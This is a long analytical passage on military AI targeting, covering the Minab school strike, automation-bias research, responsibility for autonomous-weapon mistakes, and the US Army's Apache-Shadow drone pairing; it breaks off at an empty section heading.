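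The table leaves out breaks and the queues that form when targets arrive in bursts, so the real times could be shorter. They could also be much longer for targets that staff had prepared before the war. If comparing an old file with a new satellite image takes half an hour, 13,000 files would take 6,500 hours. Twenty people working 12 hours a day would need 27 days, and 200 people would need less than three.

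Preparation for the war with Iran was hurried. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. Each target came with large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and a pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school had begun sending pupils home because the war had started, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect them.

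Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American. Airwars cites video, located by the investigative group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk missile hitting the military compound next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In March a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times. President Trump had blamed an Iranian missile, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

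The school building was once part of the compound, a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but was walled off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had posted photographs of its pupils online for years. The preliminary investigation found that Centcom officers nevertheless took the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

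American intelligence analysts noticed the change as early as 2019, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which relayed US reporting from September. They recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so a reviewer who opened the target's file in that database would not have found the note.

Staff may have had another chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, that officials had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

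Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by October the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the November elections.

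### What is unknown about the role of AI

In March, officials considered AI an "unlikely" cause of the strike and human error a probable one, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. However, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that investigators had found overreliance on AI to be a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. These reports are compatible if the software did not make the original mistake but people's reliance on it made them less likely to look for one.

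No published evidence shows that AI first proposed the school as a target. The old record and the coordinates taken from it are enough to explain how the building got onto the list. A similar mistake led an American bomber to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven, killing three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his officers had misidentified the building and that military databases still listed the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

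The evidence better supports the idea that people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. According to CCTV, US officials said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, some staff may have skipped a human check because they believed the software was doing it.

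That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that software did issue warnings. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, or to different people. The remedy depends on which account is right. If no program flagged the old data, the Pentagon needs one that does, or more analysts. If officials ignored warnings that worked, it needs a rule against ignoring them to save time.

Haste may also have contributed. Defense One argued in March that Maven had allowed targeting to move faster than people could validate the targets. This is plausible for a day with about 1,000 suggested targets. But the record had been wrong for roughly ten years, and a reviewer who read only that record could have made the same mistake even with a whole afternoon. As Semafor points out, reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone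 asked for that comparison, who reviewed this target, how long they spent on it, or what Maven showed them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong suggestion, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Centcom staff who waited for Maven to flag old data would have made the second mistake. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

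Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The volunteers had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each volunteer completed ten timed rounds:

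1. The volunteer saw a partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds and identified it.
2. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an identification. The researchers presented this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.
3. The volunteer kept or changed the first answer. The advice was right in some rounds and wrong in others, at random.

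Horowitz and Kahn report in their abstract that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make new staff trust it more without making them better at spotting errors, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

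In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 23 per cent. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether human or AI. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested made little difference to the comparison group.

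The researchers interpret this as evidence that military education may help people trust AI the right amount. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the difference may reflect skill at the task rather than resistance to automation bias. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

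Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though it shows what training could achieve. The cadets also made their decisions about pictures in a 12-minute survey, with no lives at stake and without having just worked a night shift.

The experiments are also limited because the advice was wrong in half of the conditions that included it, which gave volunteers reason to be suspicious. Kahn and her co-authors cite earlier research by Lyell and Coiera in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen Maven get 200 targets right in a row may therefore be less alert than the cadets were and catch a smaller share of the software's errors, even though better software makes fewer of them.

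### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot software misidentified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. A British board of inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their display with the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Although they had the authority to refuse to fire, they had little information that would have given them a reason to do so.

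A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating. It counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, half of the system's alarms would be false even if its software mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. The crews had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which a far larger share of alarms would be real.

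Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, design and procedure can reduce automation bias. Their case studies include Army and Navy air-defence incidents. In the Tornado case, a working link to other radars would probably have helped the Patriot crew more than being told to be sceptical.

People can also make a fatal mistake by overruling a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

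### Human judgment under pressure

Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, wants a person to make every lethal decision in close combat. He says that "AI computes; it does not judge," and believes that more data and computing power will not enable software to read behaviour and context as a soldier does.

This argument supports the judgment of a soldier in the street better than that of a reviewer in a headquarters. The soldier can wait, move to another position or shout a warning and see how the person reacts. The reviewer may have only ten minutes, a still picture and a label attached by software, which provide little of the context that Ramos values.

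Ramos's own mistake in Afghanistan also shows how evidence can mislead a careful person. Snipers and machine-gunners who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see movement as hostile, so their reports may have been weaker confirmation than they seemed.

In Ukraine, the pressure on reviewers comes from the number of targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, an average of one every 50 seconds. Frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Ukrainian officials say the platform filters targets but people still make the decisions. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" its suggestions.

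The volume of detections creates a serious risk that review exists in name only, but it does not prove that this has happened. Many of the 12,000 detections never lead to an attack, because ammunition is scarce and several detections may show the same vehicle. To show that review is nominal, researchers would need to know how long Ukrainian staff spend on each target and how many they reject. The Cipher Brief says rubber-stamping has occurred in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to check the Lavender system's suggestions were probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

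Supporters of a larger role for software can point to mistakes that people made before Maven was widely used. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and an August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Before the 2021 strike, American observers had followed the victims' car around Kabul for about eight hours. They had far more time than the reviewers in the table, but they interpreted what they saw based on an early, mistaken suspicion.

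Software does not get tired, and it could check every file for things people forget. It could compare the date of the intelligence with the date of the newest image, look for new walls, and search other databases for notes like the one about Minab. If it flagged one target in ten, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could together spend seven hours on each flagged target at the average pace in Iran. The other nine in ten would get no human review, so this approach would be safe only if the software missed very few errors.

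It is hard to judge from old figures whether Maven would help human analysts. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Both the software and the models inside it have changed since then. Even then, the analysts were wrong about one object in six, so Maven could still have helped them if it made different mistakes.

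### When a signature carries information

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval adds information only if the reviewer is less likely to approve a wrong target than a correct one.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of the correct targets and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. About 912 targets pass, of which ten are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The reviewer also rejects about 48 correct targets. If a hurried reviewer signs off each decision but approves 99 per cent of both correct and wrong targets, the error rate stays at 5 per cent.

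A second reviewer helps only by bringing something new. If the second reviewer has separate evidence and also misses one wrong target in five, two of the 50 wrong targets get through both reviews. If both reviewers read the same outdated record, the second will probably approve the same ten wrong targets as the first. Ten more people approving the Minab file might not have saved the school, but checking a recent satellite image could have.

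This is also why the value of a human check varies so much between tasks. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Anyone asked to approve them would be working from roughly the same sensor data as the interceptor, a moment later. But a reviewer checking a fixed building usually has time to find out who is inside.

A force that has to cut its targeting staff should therefore cut those who pass files between offices before analysts who update the database and look at new images. It should also check whether its remaining reviewers are catching errors. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy workloads as a warning sign, although a good reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every proposal were correct.

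A better test would be to plant known errors among the real proposals, with safeguards to stop anyone from attacking the planted targets. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. A headquarters could, for example, plant a file for a former base that is now a clinic and see whether anyone rejects it. If reviewers approve the planted errors as readily as the real targets, they need more time or better evidence, and until they get it, the headquarters should not count their approval as a safeguard.

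## Who answers for a machine's mistake

When a reviewer approves a wrong target, even in 20 seconds, investigators can identify who made the decision. If a drone chooses its own target and kills the wrong people, they have no such person to start from and must work out whether anybody deserves blame. That is harder when a force has cut the posts of the people who could have prevented the deaths.

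### The responsibility gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the debate to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so nobody can be responsible for it. Applied to weapons, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a death only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen the result.
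2. An autonomous weapon can wrongly kill people in a way that nobody controlled or foresaw.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some wrongful deaths.

Robillard (2017) rejects this argument in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, but distinguishes it from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments, which better policy could ease. If the argument is sound, even a careful government would face the problem.

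The best-known version of this argument is Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which adds that a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, enemies deserve that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

In his example, an aircraft run by an advanced AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned. It recognised the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

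- **The programmers.** If they warned that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns will also come to make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control.
- **The commander.** An artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.
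- **The machine.** Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. A machine that could suffer would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would spare nobody.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act for themselves but cannot be held fully responsible. An army could hold the commander responsible instead, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the commander, and that blaming nobody would be unfair to the victims.

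This conclusion does not apply to today's weapons. Sparrow's aircraft has purposes of its own, whereas he writes that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that mistakes a bus for an army lorry has not decided to kill the passengers. But the second premise could be true of the drone if nobody could have foreseen its mistake. Sparrow also recognises that human approval does not fully solve the problem, because a pilot who relies on an AI's false information may not deserve the blame.

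### Negligence, compensation and ordinary mistakes

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, and he is plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Likewise, someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent. A commander who sends out a weapon that is not competent for its task is responsible in the same way, however independently the weapon behaves.

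That works better for a bad weapon than for a good one that occasionally fails. For the good one, Simpson and Müller assign responsibility in advance, as engineers do with a bridge. A regulator decides how reliable the bridge must be (its "tolerance level"), the engineer has to build it to that standard, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. The driver is to blame if a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge.

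For weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only within its stated limits. If everyone did so, the weapon might still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants it attacked, and nobody would deserve blame for that death. Simpson and Müller accept that blameless killings can happen but deny that this makes the weapon unethical. They require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

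The first condition concerns total risk, not the error rate, so a force could fail it even with a more accurate weapon if it makes more attacks. Suppose a human force makes 100 attacks and four wrongly kill civilians. If drones halve the error rate but their low cost leads the force to make 300 attacks, six will wrongly kill civilians.

Making the state liable avoids the search for a guilty individual. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that under Article 4 of the international articles on state responsibility, a state answers for what its organs do, whoever or whatever carried out the act. Crootof concludes in *War Torts* that nobody is directly liable for a violation if nobody intended it or acted recklessly, and proposes making the state liable instead. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money, so a victim's family could receive compensation without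 proving that anyone committed a crime. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and an officer who had reduced the checks on the system might lose nothing.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the accountability gap is not new, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime. In his view, autonomous weapons matter only if they make such cases more common. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap already exists but does not agree that armies must accept it. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers in this way, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

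Heller's point is strong for a single mistake. But a fault in recognition software affects every drone that uses it, while one soldier's poor eyesight affects only that soldier's targets. The people who approve the software can therefore do far more harm through carelessness than one soldier can, which is a reason to hold them to a higher standard.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

Lawyers often look to command responsibility to close the gap. In 1945 a US military commission applied an early form of it to Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, contain later versions. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, identifies three elements common to them:

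1. The commander had effective control over a subordinate, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes.
2. The commander knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was committing crimes or about to do so. The Rome Statute asks whether a military commander "should have known".
3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

A captain who hears that a platoon is shooting prisoners and does nothing meets all three conditions for command responsibility, but a captain whose drone hits a bus does not. Some lawyers reply that commanders control an autonomous weapon much as they control soldiers, since they can withdraw it or confine it to an area. Spadaro answers that commanders do the same with every other weapon, including missiles, and that these are not considered subordinates.

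Command responsibility also depends on a crime by the subordinate, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. Those who would apply the doctrine to machines point out that a commander may be responsible even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. But such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine always lacks intent. A commander also cannot punish a drone or refer it to prosecutors, so treating it as a subordinate would impose duties that no commander could fulfil. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) attributes the difficulty to a body of law that has largely assumed human offenders.

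Commanders still have command responsibility for the people who operate the machine. If an operator deliberately sends drones against a market, and the commander knows and does nothing, the commander can be guilty. A commander who launches an unlawful attack can also be directly responsible for it, even if no subordinate is involved. However, Bo notes that such war crimes have required direct intent, which is absent from most mistakes. Bo expects liability to depend increasingly on what risks a person knew about and whether they failed to supervise or stop the weapon.

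### One mistaken strike

Suppose a commander sends 50 drones, each carrying several small bombs, to search a road for an hour and attack one model of army lorry. One operator watches them and can call off any attack. An aid agency has bought old army lorries of that model and painted them white. A drone bombs one and kills the two people inside.

| | What they knew | What they could have stopped |
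|---|---|---|
| Operator | A drone had found a lorry | This attack, by looking at the picture in time |
| Commander | The software had passed its tests, and civilians sometimes used the road | The whole search, or the plan to have one person watch 50 drones |
| Developer | Almost all the training pictures showed green lorries | The release of the software before more testing |
| State | The foreign ministry had a list of the agency's lorries, which the commander never saw | The strike, by sharing the list or ordering closer supervision |

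The operator was busy checking another drone and deserves little blame. The commander's blame depends on what a reasonable inquiry would have found. If one call to the foreign ministry would have produced the list, the commander was careless, though probably not a war criminal. The developer is at fault if it hid the weakness in the training pictures. If it disclosed the weakness, much of the responsibility passes to the officials who bought the software and the commander who used it. The state is responsible either way, because its armed forces carried out the strike.

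Each of the four had part of the information or control needed to prevent the deaths, and together they had enough. Bo therefore wants the law to treat such errors as failures of the whole system of people and machines. But spreading control so widely risks letting everyone excuse themselves. Bo cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how, even in ordinary strikes, commanders can blame the intelligence while the staff who prepared the target blame pressure from the commander.

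If the agency had bought the lorries that morning and told nobody, and thorough tests had found no problem with white ones, perhaps nobody would have been careless. The responsibility gap is real in this case, but it arises only when everyone has taken reasonable care, so it is much narrower than the general argument suggests. A force that assumes its mistakes are of this kind will not look for the ministry's list.

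"The commander" may also be several people. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* asks which commander is responsible, at which stage and for what, once combat moves faster than people can decide. One officer may have approved the software, another may have decided that a single operator could watch 50 drones, and a third may have chosen the road. If the third had no power to add operators, the second bears more responsibility.

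### Blame without control

The number of drones per operator largely determines how many attacks go unchecked. Suppose each of the 50 drones sends two alerts an hour and attacks 20 seconds after each one unless the operator stops it, and that checking an alert takes the full 20 seconds. The operator receives 100 alerts an hour, one every 36 seconds on average. If they come at random, about 36 of the 100 will arrive while the operator is checking another, so nobody will check them.

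With ten operators watching five drones each, only about five of the same 100 alerts would go unchecked. The software and the stop button are the same in both cases. The officer who assigned one operator instead of ten caused about 31 more unchecked attacks an hour, and the operator could have done almost nothing about them.

Yet the operator is the easiest person to blame, because records will show that the operator had the authority to stop the attack and did not. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. The nearest human operators were blamed for faults in supposedly foolproof technology. If courts begin to punish failures to stop a weapon, as Bo expects, operators of large groups of drones could be in the same position.

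Spadaro argues that people can be blamed only for wrongful acts they could have avoided, and that convicting an operator who could not have intervened would damage the legitimacy of criminal law. Swarms make intervention even harder, since their operators have little control over any single machine. An operator who fell asleep or ignored a clear warning would still deserve blame. To tell whether an operator was negligent or unable to intervene, investigators would need to know how many alerts had arrived in the minute before the strike.

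The opposite danger is that people stop feeling responsible. Zampaglione and colleagues write of a "moral buffer" between people and what an autonomous weapon does. Both dangers can occur in the same unit if senior officers feel that the machine made the decision, while the operator takes the punishment.

### The Australian proposals and the American memorandum

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike at 02:47. An ally supplied the AI model, which gives the target a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the officer has met, spent 16 hours studying the target. The officer's legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. The strike goes well, but the officer spends the next six months wondering what standard applied, because published Australian doctrine did not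 set one.

The article offers five procedures as "exemplars only", for units to adapt:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- Staff flag recommendations if the model came from an ally, has recently changed or used data of unknown origin. A flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what staff must record and when they must review the strike afterwards.
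- A second officer has to agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- The unit records every AI-derived strike, and a higher headquarters reviews the records together.

The legal officer's first question is the most useful, because it could expose a mistake in the model. But asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, which is enough to confirm that someone has already found independent evidence but not to look for any. That search would have to happen during the 16 hours beforehand. The second officer would be hard for a force short of people to provide, because someone would have to fill that seat day and night. Flags take little effort, but in a coalition that shares its software most recommendations might carry one, and staff would soon stop noticing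 them.

All five procedures assume that a person decides on each strike. For the 50 drones on the road, they could be applied only once, before launch. The article bases its strike records on command responsibility, which fits the officers and staff who use the model but not the model itself. It also reports no trials, so nobody yet knows whether the procedures catch errors or how much time they take. With the procedures, commanders would at least know in advance what a careful decision involves, which makes it fairer to judge them afterwards.

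NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, uses stronger language, stating that "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable". But this applies only to obligations such as protecting free speech and privacy, which do not cover the two people in the aid lorry. Like most presidential orders, the memorandum also says that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that it sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting even for the obligations it lists. American officers still answer for unlawful attacks under military law, which the memorandum does not change.

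### What logs, limits and testing can do

*Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control. Under this approach, a commander must understand the weapon, limit its use and be able to find out what went wrong, but need not direct every shot. Testing, limits and logs serve these needs, and all take fewer people than approving each attack.

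Suppose a force makes 1,000 autonomous attacks a month and 20 hit the wrong target. Approving each attack beforehand, at two minutes apiece, would take only 33 hours a month, but it would require about five people because someone would have to be on duty day and night. Three investigators working office hours could check every attack afterwards, spending half an hour comparing each log with other evidence. One investigator could check a random tenth of the attacks in less than a third of their working time and would find about two of the 20 mistakes. That might be enough to show that the software has a fault, but the relatives of most of the victims would get no explanation.

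The other evidence is essential because the log alone might not reveal a mistake. The log of the strike on the aid lorry would show the correct model of vehicle, a high confidence score, and an attack inside the permitted area and hour. Nothing in it would look wrong until somebody asked the aid agency. Even a thorough investigation gives the families no answer if the government withholds the result, as advisers reportedly wanted to do with the report on Minab.

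Testing makes mistakes easier to foresee, which makes it easier to say who should have prevented them. But Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn that testing an AI model can take longer than producing the next version, and that small changes in training can significantly alter its behaviour. If the developer retrained the drones' software the night before the strike, the commander's test report covered the previous version, which may have behaved differently. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review continues throughout development. The Cove suggests requiring a new legal review when a model changes. Either proposal would require specialists, though fewer than checking every target would.

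None of these measures replaces a person who has the time and the communications link to act on a fact that emerges after launch, such as white paint on a lorry. Sparrow thinks the relatives deserve a person who accepts responsibility for the decision and can give reasons for it, and a log is no substitute for that.

A force that cuts its supervisors could at least require the officer who sets the number of drones per operator to sign for that number and for the share of attacks the force expects to go unchecked. This would require no extra staff. If a drone then hit an aid lorry while its operator was busy with another drone, investigators would know which officer could have assigned more operators.

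## How command habits and organisation slow adoption

Even when a machine could save labour and the rules allow it, a force may keep working as before. Some of the delay comes from written rules that a superior can rewrite, such as the requirement for senior review of autonomous weapons. The rest comes from habit. Officers who have spent their careers in helicopters may treat a drone as an accessory, commanders may insist on approving things that no rule reserves for them, and crews may refuse equipment they have never seen work. Orders do little to change these habits. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that the US Army took 12 years, from 2013 to 2025, to replace even its fitness test.

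Pay and promotion reinforce these habits. Army drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial jobs that come with their rank. Participants in the Army's AI scholar programme have done worse in promotions than the Army as a whole. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed investing in more drones, warning that if the drone fleet grew too big, "you start taking away from manned platforms". But a force that wants machines to free people would buy drones in order to rely less on crewed aircraft.

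### Apaches and Shadows

The Army spent a decade trying to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones. The idea came from Iraq, where in 2006 an aviation brigade teamed a drone unit, Task Force ODIN, with an Apache battalion to hunt for roadside bombs and important targets. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, says that 80 per cent of missions succeeded when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together, counting a mission as a success if it killed the enemy without American casualties. These are his own figures, and it is unclear how similar the missions were.

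*Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) attributes the success to flexibility. The task force chose armed or unarmed drones to suit each mission and kept changing their hardware and software. When ground towers could not relay radio messages far enough, soldiers equipped drones to do it. Ball passed these lessons on to Army leaders, who did not build on them.

The Army returned to the idea in 2014 because it was retiring its scout helicopter, the Kiowa Warrior, and needed another way to find targets. It chose the Shadow drone, which was familiar, available and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle. The first squadron to own both Apache helicopters and Shadows formed at Fort Bliss, Texas, in March 2015, according to MilitarySpot's *First Unit Fields Apache-Shadow Combo* (2015). Its commander said that helicopter and drone crews had previously answered to different superiors, whose orders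 sometimes kept them from working together, and that putting them under a single commander would remove these "friction points".

The drones supplemented the helicopters. In a 2014 report carried by MilitarySpot, an Army official reassured Kiowa pilots that Apaches, not Shadows, were replacing their aircraft. Each new squadron would therefore need Apache crews as well as people to fly and repair the drones. An Apache pilot could watch a Shadow's video in the cockpit and temporarily steer the drone, which kept the pilot in charge but gave a busy crew more to do.

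The squadron went to Iraq that summer, and officials quoted in Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* said that its Shadows had made a "significant impact". The Army planned ten such squadrons. Steckler, who joined one in 2016, describes the two aircraft as a poor match. Apache crews could launch at a moment's notice, but the Shadow took a long time to launch, needed a solid runway and could not fly in winds that the Apaches routinely handled. The squadrons practised approaching undetected, but the Shadow was so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower. A badly placed antenna also hampered the link to the cockpit.

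Helicopter and drone crews were also poorly integrated. Helicopter crews trained in Alabama and drone crews in Arizona, and the warrant officers who led drone platoons did not need experience operating drones. When a Shadow drone crashed, the unit held nearly the same investigation as for a helicopter, although the drone was far cheaper and carried nobody. This discouraged crews from finding out what the drone could do.

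When mid-ranking officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed poor leadership or a lack of effort, so junior officers pressed on and reported progress rather than problems. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion. The squadron had been the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but the exercise was designed around the Shadow's limits. Meanwhile, some squadrons left their Shadows at home when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander told Steckler that the unit already had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft there.

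The Army phased out the Shadow in 2024, calling it "not capable" on today's battlefield, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones* (2024). The Army ended the pairing programme in 2025 and has since disbanded the squadrons. Steckler estimates that the effort cost hundreds of millions of dollars and took millions of working hours. Two million hours is ten years of full-time work for 100 people.

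A poor choice of drone explains much of the failure. Apache pilots from Fort Carson, Colorado, worked with a different drone, the Gray Eagle, in the Middle East in 2023, and one pilot told AviationPros that it could provide information 20 to 30 minutes before the helicopters arrived. But the drone was not the only problem. A former Shadow operator recalls that infantry units had valued the Shadow for surveillance, while aviation units considered it "just a liability". Putting both crews under one commander had settled who gave the orders, but the crews still had different training and launch times, and their safety procedures were designed for helicopters.

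A machine added to an unchanged unit needs its own crew, maintenance and paperwork. It frees people only if the unit also gives up some of its old work, which the Apache squadrons never planned to do. Steckler was a participant and wants drones to have a larger role, but the squadrons that left their Shadow drones behind evidently agreed that the pairing was not helping them.

### The approvals behind an ordinary flight

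Before an Army aviation unit flies a medium-sized drone like the Shadow, it needs an approved schedule, a risk assessment, a mission brief, maintenance inspections and preflight checks. Staff may also have to request a radio frequency and keep the drone's route clear of other aircraft and artillery fire. Clearance to fire is a separate step.

| Step | What it prevents | How a force could save labour |
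|---|---|---|
| Inspections and preflight checks | A faulty drone falling on people | Do fewer checks on small drones that fly once |
| Airspace coordination | A collision with a helicopter, or a shell hitting the drone | Let software propose and reserve routes |
| Frequency request | Interference, including from friendly jammers | Assign frequencies automatically |
| Risk assessment and mission brief | A crew overlooking a hazard or misunderstanding the task | Cover a series of similar flights at once |
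| Approved schedule | Two missions needing the same crew or aircraft | Let a more junior officer approve it |

Inspections and airspace coordination protect people even though the drone carries nobody, because helicopters fly in the same airspace and soldiers work below. Frequencies also need to be coordinated, and units in Ukraine have had trouble with both friendly fire and interference. The schedule mostly organises work, so a senior officer who insists on signing every schedule adds delay without making anyone much safer.

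Suppose these steps take four hours of staff time per flight, of which the schedule, risk assessment and brief take three. Ten flights a day would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. If one schedule, assessment and brief covered all ten flights, the total would fall to 13 hours, less than a day's work for two people. Every drone would still get its own inspection and airspace slot. Army units already shorten several steps in combat and do not need many of the steps for small, expendable drones.

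### Testing and trust

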